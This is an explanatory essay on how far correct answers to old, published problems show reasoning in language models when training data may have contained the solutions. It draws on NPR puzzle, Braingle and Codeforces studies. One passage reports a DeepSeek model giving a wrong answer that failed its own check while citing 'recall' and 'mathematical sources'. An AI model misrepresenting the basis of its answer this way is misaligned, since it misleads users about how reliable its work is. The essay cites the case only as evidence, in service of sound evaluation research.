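# Old, Publicly Solved Problems as a Test of AI Reasoning, and the Risk That the Answers Were in the Training Data

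## What solving an old problem can show

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People measure a model's abilities by giving it problems to solve, very often old ones such as olympiad questions, published brainteasers, textbook exercises, and software bugs that programmers fixed years ago. An old solved problem is one whose statement and solution were both public before the tested model's training data ended, and usually before language models existed. Evaluators can grade the model against an answer that people have already checked, and there is often a record of how hard people found the problem. But the published solution may also have been in the training data, so the model may give the right answer only because it learned from that text.

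How strongly a correct answer is evidence of reasoning depends on how often a model that could not work the problem out would get it right anyway, and evaluators rarely know that rate.

### Training and the cutoff

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. They first collect text from across the internet, clean it and remove duplicates. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples. Whenever it predicts wrongly, an algorithm slightly changes its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and solve tasks by training it on chosen examples, rewarding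 replies that people prefer and, in mathematics and programming, rewarding answers that a program can verify. Finally, they connect the model to other software, often including web search.

The training cutoff is the date after which little or no text entered the training data. Companies usually publish it as a single month, which is misleading. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" for several models, meaning the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Haiku 4.5 that date is February 2025, but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* states that the model was trained on data up to July 2025. The model may therefore have seen a solution published in April 2025, so the later date is safer for judging whether it could have remembered an answer.

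Outsiders can also try to measure a cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which the quality of the answers suddenly dropped. For xAI's Grok-4, the drop came in late 2024, which fits its declared cutoff of November 2024, though the model gave November 2023 when asked. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024. For events between those dates, it gave middling answers and refused almost half the questions. The researchers suspect that a first round of pretraining ended in early 2023 and that later rounds added newer text selectively. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a drop in September 2023, although its declared cutoff was July 2024.

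A measured drop shows when a model's knowledge becomes thin, which is the earliest date the training data could have ended. The data could still include a few later pages, and a few are enough for contamination. *Dated Data* (2024) found that web archives labelled with one date contain many much older pages, so a model's knowledge of a given source can also stop well before the date its developer reports.

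Post-training makes the cutoff date even less clear, because it draws on other material. Anthropic (2026) describes the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models, possibly with some user data. Any of these sources can contain a test problem that the original web crawl missed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's performance on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) improved after researchers published papers evaluating it, and takes this as a sign that the test questions had reached later training through user data. This inference is plausible, but it rests on timing. Exposure can also accumulate across pre-training and post-training, since a public benchmark from before the cutoff can enter both, as *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training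 for Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

A training cutoff cannot keep answers from a model that can search the web during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, checked which pages Google's Gemini Deep Research visited while it answered 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. For 60 of the questions, it opened a page that contained both the question and the answer.

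### Contamination, recall and reasoning

Contamination is the presence in the training data of a test problem, its solution, or a close copy of either. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common routes. A web crawler can copy the benchmark's own files. Problems can also appear in blogs, teaching materials, solution write-ups, and the question-and-answer collections that developers use in post-training. Sometimes a developer includes the test on purpose to rank higher on a leaderboard. Developers can delete exact copies, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussion threads and synthetic data derived from the original may remain. A search for matching strings does not find semantic duplicates, which are texts that state the same problem in different words.

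Recall means producing an answer because the training data contained it or a close copy of it. Reasoning means reaching an answer by steps that would also work on a problem of the same kind the model had never seen. An evaluator cannot identify reasoning just by reading the steps a model writes out, because the definition depends on whether those steps would work on a different problem. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, describes how researchers at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning text with wrong or irrelevant text, and the model's performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse.

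A model trained on data that contains a test question will not necessarily recall the answer. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, inserted five copies of the questions from two well-known test sets, one of school mathematics and one of short programming tasks, near the start of a long stretch of further pretraining. The contaminated models at first scored higher than clean ones, but the advantage faded as training continued, sometimes almost to zero. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers post-trained a model on three full copies of six test sets in mathematics and science. The average score rose considerably, from 42% to 53%, but the score on one set, a 2023 school competition, did not change, even though the model had just seen every question three times.

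A model may never output text that it has demonstrably memorized. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) found 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* memorized, by a statistical criterion. But some of the memorized passages in the books it examined were so improbable that no realistic number of attempts would produce them.

Models also differ enormously in how much of a public test they can recite. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a probe of four public base models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, let it keep generating text after its answer, and checked whether it reproduced other questions from the same test word for word, with their reference answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming exercises from 2021, including a typing error in one of the originals. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base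 reproduced 9%. All four models scored zero on the mathematics set MATH-500, but the matching rule ignored paraphrases, so this shows little more than that they did not recite it word for word under this probe. The chance of recall therefore depends on both the model and the problem, and cannot be judged from the problem's age alone.

### Three dates

Whether a model could have memorized a solution depends on three dates: when someone posed the problem, when a solution became public, and when the model's training data ended. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured an answer. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, a result discussed in Quanta Magazine. That model had no published solution to draw on. Claude Haiku 4.5 has none either,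 because its training data ended ten months earlier. Claude Fable 5.1's training data runs to June 2026 and may include the proof.

| Order of the dates | What the training data could contain | What a correct answer can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Posed and solved before the cutoff | The problem, its solution, and copies and discussions of both | Recall or reasoning |
| Posed before the cutoff, solved after it | The problem, partial results and failed attempts | Reasoning, perhaps with remembered parts, unless the solution leaked in later |
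| Posed before the cutoff, never solved | The problem, partial results and failed attempts | A new solution, once someone has checked it |
| Posed after the cutoff | Similar problems and general methods | Reasoning, unless the "new" problem is an old one in disguise |

Problems published after a model's cutoff seem less likely to have been in its training data, and evaluators use them to look for a cutoff gap, the difference in a model's accuracy between problems published before its cutoff and those published after. This advantage lasts only until newer models have later cutoffs. Anthropic lists June 2026 as the cutoff for all four of its current models, so a contest problem from spring 2026 predates their cutoff, even though it was new to the models of a year ago. Unsolved problems have no answer key, and checking a proposed solution can take experts weeks. A problem on a list of open questions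 may also have a solution already, in a paper that the list's keeper missed.

### The case for old problems, and the case against

One advantage of old solved problems is that their answers are reliable. When thousands of contestants and their teachers have worked through an olympiad problem over thirty years, a wrong official answer has had little chance of surviving. New test sets, by contrast, contain mistakes. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) refers to audits that traced differences in models' scores to ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. Correcting the errors sometimes changed which model scored higher.

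Old problems also come with a record of how difficult people found them. Competition organisers often publish how many contestants solved each problem, and the history of a conjecture shows how long people who cared about it failed to settle it. A newly written question comes with only its author's guess at its difficulty. Human difficulty is a rough guide to difficulty for machines, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current systems "jagged" because they do well on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks, a pattern nobody could notice without a record of what people find difficult.

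Nobody wrote or chose these problems with language models in mind, either. Modern test builders often do think about models, which can bias a test in two ways that a puzzle from 1975 avoids. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from 2025, discarded questions that leading models of the time already answered correctly. This makes the test hard, but it also lowers the scores of those models in particular and makes any comparison with people awkward. An author can also drift toward writing the sort of question that models handle well.

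The last advantage of old problems is that they are free and anyone can repeat the test. A new set of hard problems needs paid specialists to write it and secrecy to protect it, and it becomes less useful once published because later models may train on it.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) points out that if every model has memorized a test to a similar degree, all the scores rise together and the ranking stays the same. Contamination would then matter less for comparing models. But models may not memorize equally. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the best average of four models over 20 test sets, 85.2. When the researchers marked as wrong every question it could recite, its average fell to 68.6, the worst of the four. This recount is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorized,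 and the comparison covers only four models. Still, recitation rates of 96% and 9% on one test make equal memorization unlikely.

One serious objection to all this is that people have had longer to copy, translate, discuss and reword old problems than newer ones. Copies matter because repetition drives memorization. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which models reproduced less of their training data verbatim when developers had removed duplicate passages from it. It also describes work in which even noisy or partly masked versions of test examples raised scores almost as much as clean examples did.

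Web searches give a rough picture of how exposure grows with age, though age is only part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues ran a model called Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions and recorded when its searches turned up the answer to the question it was working on. This happened for about a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, from 2022, and about 1% of those in MedXpertQA, from 2025. They attribute the difference to older sets having been online longer, with exam-preparation sites and forums sharing the questions. But the figure was below 3% for MedQA, which dates from 2021 and is older than both.

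According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), easy questions are more likely to appear verbatim in training data, while hard ones, which specialists write under controlled conditions, circulate less. That seems right for purpose-built tests, but it probably doesn't hold for famous old problems, since the hardest question of an olympiad is often the one with the most published solutions.

*MathConstruct* (2025) offers more reassuring evidence. It notes that training sets commonly include olympiad problems, yet when it used a language model to reword its own olympiad-style problems, the tested models' scores barely changed. One of the 12 models, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored about 4 percentage points lower on the reworded set, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for running 12 comparisons. However, many of the problems had already been modified before the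 comparison, and rewording a problem doesn't change its answer, so the test would not detect a model that had learned the answer from a paraphrase.

An evaluator also cannot rule out contamination simply by checking for it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a systematic review of 55 studies, which concluded that no existing detection method is consistently reliable across types of contamination, stages of training and levels of access to the model.

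### What one correct answer is worth

The objection can be put into numbers. The following ones are illustrative; nobody has measured them for a real model.

Suppose an evaluator gives a 30% chance that a model can solve a certain problem by reasoning, and suppose that a model with this ability always succeeds. A model without the ability still gets the answer right with probability *r*, by recall. After one correct answer, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model has the ability:

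P(able, given a correct answer) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × *r*)

In an imaginary group of 1,000 models, 300 can reason the problem out, and all 300 answer correctly. If *r* is 5%, 35 of the other 700 are also right. Able models then account for 300 of the 335 correct answers, so a correct answer raises the evaluator's probability that a model is able from 30% to about 90%. If *r* is 50%, 350 of the other 700 are right, able models account for 300 of the 650 correct answers, and the probability rises only to about 46%. If *r* is 100%, the probability stays at 30%.

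The 90% and 46% figures are evidence of whether the model could reason its way to the answer. They don't show whether it did so this time, because a model able to do that may also have remembered the answer.

*r* should also include lucky guesses. *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It* (2025) splits the probability of a correct answer into memorization, reasoning and guessing, and makes the same simplifying assumption that reasoning, where it happens, always works. With four options, guessing alone sets *r* at 25%, and one correct answer then raises the 30% to about 63%, even without contamination. An old problem whose answer is an unusual number or a full proof is harder to guess than a multiple-choice question.

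If recall is independent from problem to problem, ten correct answers at an *r* of 50% raise the evaluator's confidence that the model can reason above 99%. But test sets tend to enter the training data whole. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited HumanEval problems one after another in their original order, which suggests that it learned from something like the complete file. Suppose that the training data are equally likely to contain the entire set or none of it, and that a model that cannot reason answers every problem correctly in the first case and none in the second. Ten correct answers are then no stronger evidence than one, and the evaluator's confidence stays at 46%.

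An able model can still fail, so a single wrong answer doesn't prove that a model is unable to solve the problem, as it would if able models always succeeded. Suppose that an able model solves the problem by reasoning 90% of the time, and that every model, able or not, has a separate chance of recalling the answer.

| Chance of recall | Chance that the model is able, after a correct answer | Chance that it is able, after a wrong answer |
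|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 4% |
| 50% | 45% | 4% |
| 90% | 32% | 4% |

The last column does not change because a wrong answer means that recall failed too. Recall failed in the same proportion for able and unable models, so it cancels, leaving 0.03 for able models (the 30% multiplied by a 10% chance of slipping) against 0.70 for unable ones. Contamination can help a model answer correctly but does not ordinarily make it answer wrongly, so failing a problem whose solution is all over the internet is rather strong evidence that the model lacks the ability to solve it.

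Memory can also cause a failure, mostly where a problem resembles a famous one but differs in some detail. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) examines cases in which a model falls into a familiar pattern of reasoning that does not fit the question. When that pattern made up less than about 40% of the reasoning, the final answers were hardly affected, but above that share accuracy fell sharply. A wrong answer may also result from a refusal, a tight time limit or an error in the answer key. It is evidence against only the model tested. In 2025 researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models collapsed on certain puzzles, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that this came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

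### From recall to reasoning

Real answers fall along a range between pure recall and pure reasoning, but the calculation attributes each correct answer entirely to one or the other. An example is the question of how many handshakes take place when 20 people each shake hands once with everyone else (190).

A model asked how many handshakes take place when 20 people each shake hands once with everyone else may answer 190 because the training data contained that question and answer, which is verbatim recall. It may also give a paraphrased answer, taking the number from a different text about 20 football teams that play 190 matches when each pair meets once. Or the data may have contained only the method, which is to multiply the number of people by one less and halve the result. A model that applies this remembered method to 37 people gets 666, a number it may never have seen in this connection.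 A further question is how many rounds 37 people need if nobody can shake more than one hand per round. Because 37 is odd, at least one person sits out each round, so a round holds at most 18 handshakes, and 666 handshakes take at least 37 rounds. A rotating schedule shows that 37 rounds are enough. A model that had met the counting rule, the observation about odd numbers and the rotating schedule only separately would have to combine them in a new way.

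The round-robin schedule is itself an old problem with published solutions, so a model may have recalled it rather than derived it. How much of an answer is recalled depends on what was in the training data, and two models can give the same correct solution when one recalled it and the other derived it.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's mathematics model Minerva, distinguishes a strong form of memorization, in which the model has stored the test problems with their solutions, from a weaker form, in which it has stored other answers to the same questions. It found little evidence that either form explained Minerva's results. It also found that remembered facts, such as the values of square roots, were essential to good solutions, so some recall is part of doing mathematics well. There is also no sharp boundary between verbatim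 and paraphrased recall. Gan and colleagues describe research on "mosaic memory", in which a model assembles a passage from several partly overlapping texts.

Verbatim recall is the easiest of the four to spot. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) had a model solve each of nine programming problems in five separate sessions. In the two clearest cases of recall, the model produced identical code every time, in under six seconds and with no visible reasoning. The code varied on the problems the model seemed to work out, though nine problems is a very small sample. Recitation may also depend on separate parts of a network. Gülen (2025), in *New research shows AI logic survives even when its memory is erased*, reports that when researchers at the company Goodfire removed the parts that served memorization, the models lost 97% of their ability to recite training text but could still reason logically.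 Neither result helps much with detecting remembered methods, because a method applied to new numbers produces new text each time and would presumably still work after those parts were removed.

People disagree about whether applying a remembered method counts as reasoning. On the strict view, only combining methods in a new way does. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suspects that reasoning models mostly perform what he calls "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching, and that they have absorbed so many examples of worked steps that they can put together a plausible solution. Nwadike and colleagues require a search rather than novelty as such. The model must choose each step, and when to stop, based on what it has found so far. In their example, a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain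 type may need real reasoning to solve a fourth, but after 10,000 it may need only pattern completion, which they compare to muscle memory.

The other view is that applying a known method is reasoning too. A student who solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula has to see that the formula fits, put the right quantities in the right places and calculate correctly. She can use the same steps on the next equation, which meets the definition of reasoning as transfer to unseen problems. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that one wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not one calls that reasoning. For most practical purposes this seems the better standard, since most human expertise would fail a stricter one that excluded known methods.

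The dispute is partly about what "reasoning" means, but it affects the calculation because it determines what counts toward *r*. Someone who accepts remembered methods as reasoning counts only verbatim and paraphrased answers as recall, so *r* might be 5% for an obscure problem. On the strict view, every success with a textbook method also counts as recall, and *r* might be 50% or more. The same correct answer then justifies 90% confidence for the first evaluator and 46% for the second. Nearly every old solved problem has a published method, so solving one can be decent evidence that a model applies methods but is almost never good evidence that it finds new ones.

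## Radio puzzles and web brainteasers with published answers

A textbook exercise usually has a published method as well as a published answer. Many puzzles fit no standard method, so the solver has to find the key idea. Arjun Guha, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who helped build a test out of radio puzzles, said in *These researchers used NPR Sunday Puzzle questions to benchmark AI ‘reasoning’ models*, a TechCrunch article from February 2025, that it is very hard to make progress on such a problem until everything "clicks together all at once". Remembered methods therefore help a model less with these puzzles than with algebra. But puzzle archives publish the answers, and remembering an answer helps a model as much here as it does in algebra.

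### The NPR Sunday Puzzle

The American radio network NPR has run its Sunday Puzzle since 1987. Every week the host, Will Shortz, gives listeners a challenge, usually wordplay, to solve by Thursday. Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2025), in *PhD Knowledge Not Required*, collected thirteen years of transcripts from the web and turned 594 of the challenges into a test. The version they published that December, *ReasoningWeekly*, has 613.

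Each transcript contains the previous week's question and its answer, so a web crawler that copied one page got both. There are often several copies online. For example, the local station NPR Illinois and Michigan Public both published the same text for an August 2025 programme, NPR's *Sunday Puzzle* (2025). The researchers added missing dates and places to some questions and dropped those with many valid answers, but they kept most of the wording, so the editing would not have prevented a model from recalling the answers.

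A program graded each reply, ignoring capital letters and punctuation and checking that every phrase of the official answer appeared somewhere in it. This method takes little computing and anyone can repeat it, but a model that lists twenty candidates may pass because one of them is right. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), which tested models on puzzles in the same style, extracted the final answer before looking for a match.

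OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 61%. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 48% at its highest effort setting, and DeepSeek's R1 scored 36%. (The first version of the paper, from February 2025, gave 59%, 47% and 35%.) All three are early reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

Wu and colleagues thought it quite likely that models had trained on the transcripts. They compared accuracy on puzzles from before and after December 2024 and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.129). This is weak reassurance, because the weekly programme had produced perhaps 15 new puzzles by spring 2025. With so few, chance alone would typically shift a score of 61% by about 13 points in either direction, which could hide a sizeable benefit from recall. Guha told TechCrunch that he had seen no evidence of models "cheating" in this way.

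Other results from the study are better evidence about recall, although the researchers did not collect them for that purpose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 18% when it answered directly and 45% when it reasoned at length first. Both modes use the same model with the same training, so if it had simply stored the answers, it should have been able to give most of them directly. Plain recall therefore probably explains no more than the 18%. This inference is not certain, because a long search can produce a candidate that the model then recognises from its training data, much as a person may recognise a name they could not have produced.

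Results on the programme's other questions, which are much easier and which contestants answer live on air, support the same conclusion. o3-mini scored 77.7% on a set of these and at most 48% on the weekly challenges, even though the transcripts cover both. One would expect higher accuracy on the easier questions if the model was mostly working answers out.

R1 wrote "I give up" on 142 of the challenges. One of them asked for an eight-letter word of three syllables that has an I in each syllable but no I sound. R1 answered "queueing" and called this a stretch. The correct answer is "daiquiri", which 500 listeners had sent in. R1 evidently could neither work out the answer nor recall it from the show's transcript, whether or not it had trained on that transcript.

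### A puzzle about a city

One challenge asks for a major U.S. city in ten letters that can be rearranged into two five-letter synonyms. A reasoned solution might start with a list of ten-letter cities, such as Cincinnati, Pittsburgh, Louisville and Sacramento. Cincinnati looks hopeless because it has three Ns and three Is. Pittsburgh gives SPURT and BIGHT, which aren't synonyms. Sacramento has four vowels and six common consonants, so it splits in many ways. It gives OCEAN and SMART, or CAMEO and RANTS, but the words in these pairs aren't synonyms either. Taking out AROMA leaves the letters of SCENT, which is a synonym.

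A model that recalled the solution would name Sacramento and the two words, and perhaps confirm that the letters match, without mentioning other cities or failed pairs. But a model that searched and then reported only the result would write the same thing.

A correct explanation does not show that a model reasoned its way to the answer either, because anyone who has the answer can write one. When Wu and colleagues gave models the true answer and asked why it was correct, the models quickly explained it, even for puzzles they had failed to solve. A model that remembered only the word "Sacramento" could correctly explain the anagram.

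### The Braingle brainteasers

In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) graded the method as well as the answer. They scraped puzzles and their solutions from Braingle, a brainteaser website, and kept the 250 mathematics puzzles and 250 logic puzzles that its users had voted hardest. Students from a maths club then removed ambiguous puzzles, leaving 242 in mathematics and 236 in logic.

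The researchers say they collected titles, ratings and hints, but do not mention posting dates. Some of the puzzles are far older than the web. One is to find the smallest number that is the sum of two different pairs of cubes, which is 1729, famous from the mathematician G. H. Hardy's story about a taxi. Another is "Einstein's riddle", about who owns the fish, a version of which was in print by 1962. A third appears to be the sum-and-product puzzle that Hans Freudenthal published in 1969. Models will have been trained on copies of these from many places besides Braingle.

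OpenAI's o3 graded the answers by comparing them with the human solutions. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts for each model and found no mistakes. Twenty correct verdicts are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%, and some of the answers o3 graded were its own.

| Model | Mathematics | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 79.6% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.8% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 49.2% |
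| DeepSeek V3 | 58.0% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | 17.2% | 4.0% |

Han and colleagues take the scores, which are well short of 100%, as a sign that the set is "not overly prone to data contamination". They also had o3 rewrite 30 of the hardest mathematics puzzles as competition-style problems, to see whether the story format hindered the models. The three models tested did slightly better on the rewritten puzzles. So these models did not depend on Braingle's exact wording, though they could still have used a memorized answer, as with the reworded problems in *MathConstruct*.

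The new part of the study is that it grades how each puzzle was solved. Han and colleagues define brute force as an exhaustive search through the possibilities, including guess-and-check and calculations no person could feasibly do. A creative solution uses an insight that makes most of the search unnecessary. The researchers gave o3 examples of solutions with and without brute force and had it classify every solution, including the human ones. An evaluator who sees only correct answers cannot tell whether a model found the shortcut or tried a million cases, and trying cases stops working when a problem gets large enough. On 9.5% of the math puzzles, o3 used brute force where the human solution did not, and DeepSeek V3 did so on 31.2%.

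### Sandy and Sue

In one Braingle puzzle, Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, at most a million. If Sue gave Sandy a certain sum, they would have equal amounts. If Sandy gave Sue that sum instead, Sue would have twice as much as Sandy. Moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's amount.

If Sandy has *S*, Sue has *U* and the sum transferred is *x*, the two exchanges give *S* + *x* = *U* − *x* and *U* + *x* = 2(*S* − *x*). Eliminating *x* leaves 5*U* = 7*S*, so Sandy's and Sue's amounts are in the ratio 5 to 7.

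A brute-force solver now tries every pair of numbers in that ratio until one pair has the right digits. The insight is that moving a digit can be written as algebra. If Sue's amount has *n* digits, the first of which is *d*, and the remaining digits form the number *R*, then

*U* = *d* × 10^(*n*−1) + *R* and *S* = 10*R* + *d*

Putting these into 5*U* = 7*S* gives

65*R* = *d* × (5 × 10^(*n*−1) − 7)

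The left side is a multiple of 5 but the bracket is not, so *d* must be 5. That leaves 13*R* = 5 × 10^(*n*−1) − 7. Among lengths from one to six digits, only six makes the right side divisible by 13. Then *R* is 38,461, so Sue has $538,461 and Sandy has $384,615.

Han and colleagues print two of o3's responses to this puzzle. With an ordinary prompt, o3 derived the ratio and then gave the two amounts as the unique solution, citing "a direct check." The researchers interpret this as a search through all possible values. When told that brute force would earn no credit, o3 wrote out the algebra of the moved digit and reached the same amounts.

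However, even the second response does not explain why *d* is 5 and *n* is 6. It states that the right side must be divisible by 65 and then gives the values that work. A model that remembered $538,461 from Braingle could have written either response. So could a model that had never seen the puzzle but knew its repeating decimals, since 5/13 is 0.384615… and 7/13 is 0.538461…

### Style as evidence of recall

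An elegant solution may be a sign of recall rather than reasoning. By o3's classification, only about 13% of the human solutions to the mathematics puzzles use brute force, so a model that reproduced the published solutions would look insightful most of the time. A brute-force solution to a puzzle whose published solution is elegant suggests, if anything, that the model did not reproduce the published one.

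An elegant solution is only weak evidence that a model recalled the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the published solution is elegant and that an evaluator thinks recall and reasoning equally likely. Suppose also that a model recalling the solution writes an elegant one 95% of the time, and a model reasoning for itself does so 85% of the time. Seeing an elegant solution then raises the probability of recall from 50% to 53%, while seeing brute force lowers it to 25%. The second shift is useful, but a model may also remember only the answer and write a brute-force search that leads to it, which would make the shift smaller.

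Solution style also changes with the instructions. The one-paragraph prompt forbidding brute force cut o3's use of it in mathematics from 9.5% to 4.2%, again counting only puzzles where the human solution avoided it. Accuracy stayed at 79.6%.

A model's statement that it is remembering an answer is no better as evidence. One puzzle asks for a whole number that is not a palindrome (it does not read the same backwards) but whose cube is. The answer is 2201, whose cube is 10,662,526,601. A DeepSeek model tried small numbers without success, then wrote that "after some research or recalling" it thought the answer was 26. It calculated the cube of 26 as 17,576, noticed that this is not a palindrome, and gave 26 anyway, citing "mathematical sources". There was nothing to recall, because 26 is wrong. When o3 later sorted the solution's steps into creative and routine, it labelled the jump to 26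 as creative.

A mismatch with the published solution is probably the most useful stylistic evidence. On 7.5% of the mathematics puzzles, o3 avoided brute force where the human solution used it. In those cases, o3's solutions cannot be copies of Braingle's, although they might come from another site. A proper check would require comparing each solution with every version on the web, which is much more work than classifying solutions by whether they use brute force.

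### Scores of current models

o1, o3 and R1 are now obsolete, so the scores from both studies are weak evidence of what current models can do. The closest recent figures come from *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses a similar archive, Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people post puzzles they already know the answer to and mark the reply that solves them. On a sample of 255 puzzles, GPT-6.1 scored 74.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.1%, both at medium effort. For 17 of the puzzles, none of the nine models tested found the answer.

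Of the 255 puzzles, 163 dated from 2020 or earlier, so most had been online for more than five years, usually with their answers. As a check on contamination, the sample also includes 56 puzzles posted since May 2026. Sharma and colleagues do not consider this check decisive, because the newer set is small and may differ in difficulty. Three of the models, including Opus 5.5, also have training cutoffs in June 2026, so their training data could include some of these puzzles.

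Some puzzles come with hints from their authors, and removing the hints is another way to test for recall, since a model that has memorized the answer should not need them. When Sharma and colleagues did this, GPT-6.1's correct answers fell from 21 to 17 on 38 puzzles, and Opus 5.5's fell from 20 to 14 on 40. This suggests that the models used the hints on at least a few puzzles. But the numbers are small, some answers change between runs anyway, and a hint can help a model recall an answer as well as deduce it.

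### The argument from low scores

Han and colleagues' argument has some merit. A model that could recall the answer to every puzzle in a set would score close to 100%, so a model that scores 61% cannot have recalled more than 61% of the answers. The smallest model in their study scored 4% on the logic puzzles, so it can have recalled at most 4% of those answers.

But this is only an upper limit, and for stronger models it is a loose one. Suppose that a model recalls a share *m* of the answers and works out a share *a* of the rest. Its score is then

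score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *a*

The table shows what *a* would have to be for three scores, assuming the recalled puzzles are no easier or harder than the others.

| Score | Nothing recalled | 10% recalled | 50% recalled | 90% recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 18% | 9% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 61% | 61% | 57% | 22% | Impossible |
| 95% | 95% | 94% | 90% | 50% |

A model that scores 18% can't have recalled many of the answers. A model that scores 61%, as o1 did on the radio puzzles, could have recalled nothing and solved 61% of the puzzles, or recalled half of them and solved only 22% of the rest. A score of 95% puts almost no limit on recall. The argument for the Braingle set was therefore already weak for o3, which scored 79.6% in mathematics and so could have recalled up to four-fifths of the answers.

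The argument also conflates contamination with recall. The post-training experiment described earlier showed that a model can train on a test's questions without scoring any higher, so a low score does not mean the puzzles were missing from the training data. A later model trained on the same pages may recall answers that its predecessor could not, either because the pages were repeated more often in training or because the model is better at retrieving what it was trained on.

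An average also doesn't show which puzzles a model recalled. Famous ones, such as 1729 and Einstein's riddle, are the most likely, and a model could answer a few dozen of those purely from memory even if the overall score looks reassuringly low.

A model could score 95% on published puzzles because it is very good at puzzles or because the answers were in its training data. A high total doesn't show which explanation is correct, so evaluators need either new puzzles or another kind of comparison.

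*FlagEval Findings Report* uses newly written puzzles in the style of NPR's, because the weekly programme had produced too few that researchers had not already used as a test. Its team wrote 39 and kept 19, so each puzzle is worth about 5 percentage points. There is no record of how many listeners could solve them. Han and colleagues instead require visitors to share their contact details before downloading *The Brainteaser dataset*. This may keep some crawlers away from that copy, but it does not protect the originals on Braingle.

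Comparing a model's direct answers with its answers after long reasoning takes much less work, and it can still be informative when scores are high. If a new model scored 95% on the radio puzzles after reasoning but only 30% when it had to answer at once, simple recall would be a poor explanation for most of its success. If it scored 95% both ways, the comparison would not settle the matter, because the model might have memorized the answers or become able to solve the puzzles without writing anything down.

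## Codeforces, Project Euler and arXiv: comparing problems from before and after the cutoff

Programming contests regularly produce new problems, each with a date, a difficulty rating and tests that a computer can run. An evaluator can therefore give a model problems from before and after its training cutoff without writing any. If the model does much better on the older ones, its training data may have contained their solutions. Most of the research on this gap concerns GPT-4 and other models that companies have since replaced, so the scores are out of date, but the arguments about how to interpret a gap apply to any model.

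### Ten old problems and ten new ones

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the software engineer Horace He tried it on some of the easiest problems on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. The model solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones.

If a model solves ten of twenty problems and their dates make no difference, the chance that it solves exactly the ten old ones is 1 in 184,756, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. But twenty hand-picked problems may differ in more than their dates.

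*GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an essay that discusses this finding, adds a test on Codeforces problems from different times in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. The essay gives no counts, but a change in difficulty is unlikely to explain such a sudden break, since contests do not become much harder in a week. When given only the title of a problem, GPT-4 produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, with the round number off by one. It had no internet access, so it must have memorized this in training. However, it could have memorized where a problem came from without memorizing how to solve it.

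### Thousands of dated problems

In *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (2024), Roberts, Thakur and colleagues made the same comparison with 8,071 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023. They also used about 840 problems published from 2001 to 2023 on Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles usually solved by writing a program. They tested GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5-Turbo, which both had a cutoff of September 2021, and Google's Code Bison, for which they assumed a cutoff of February 2023.

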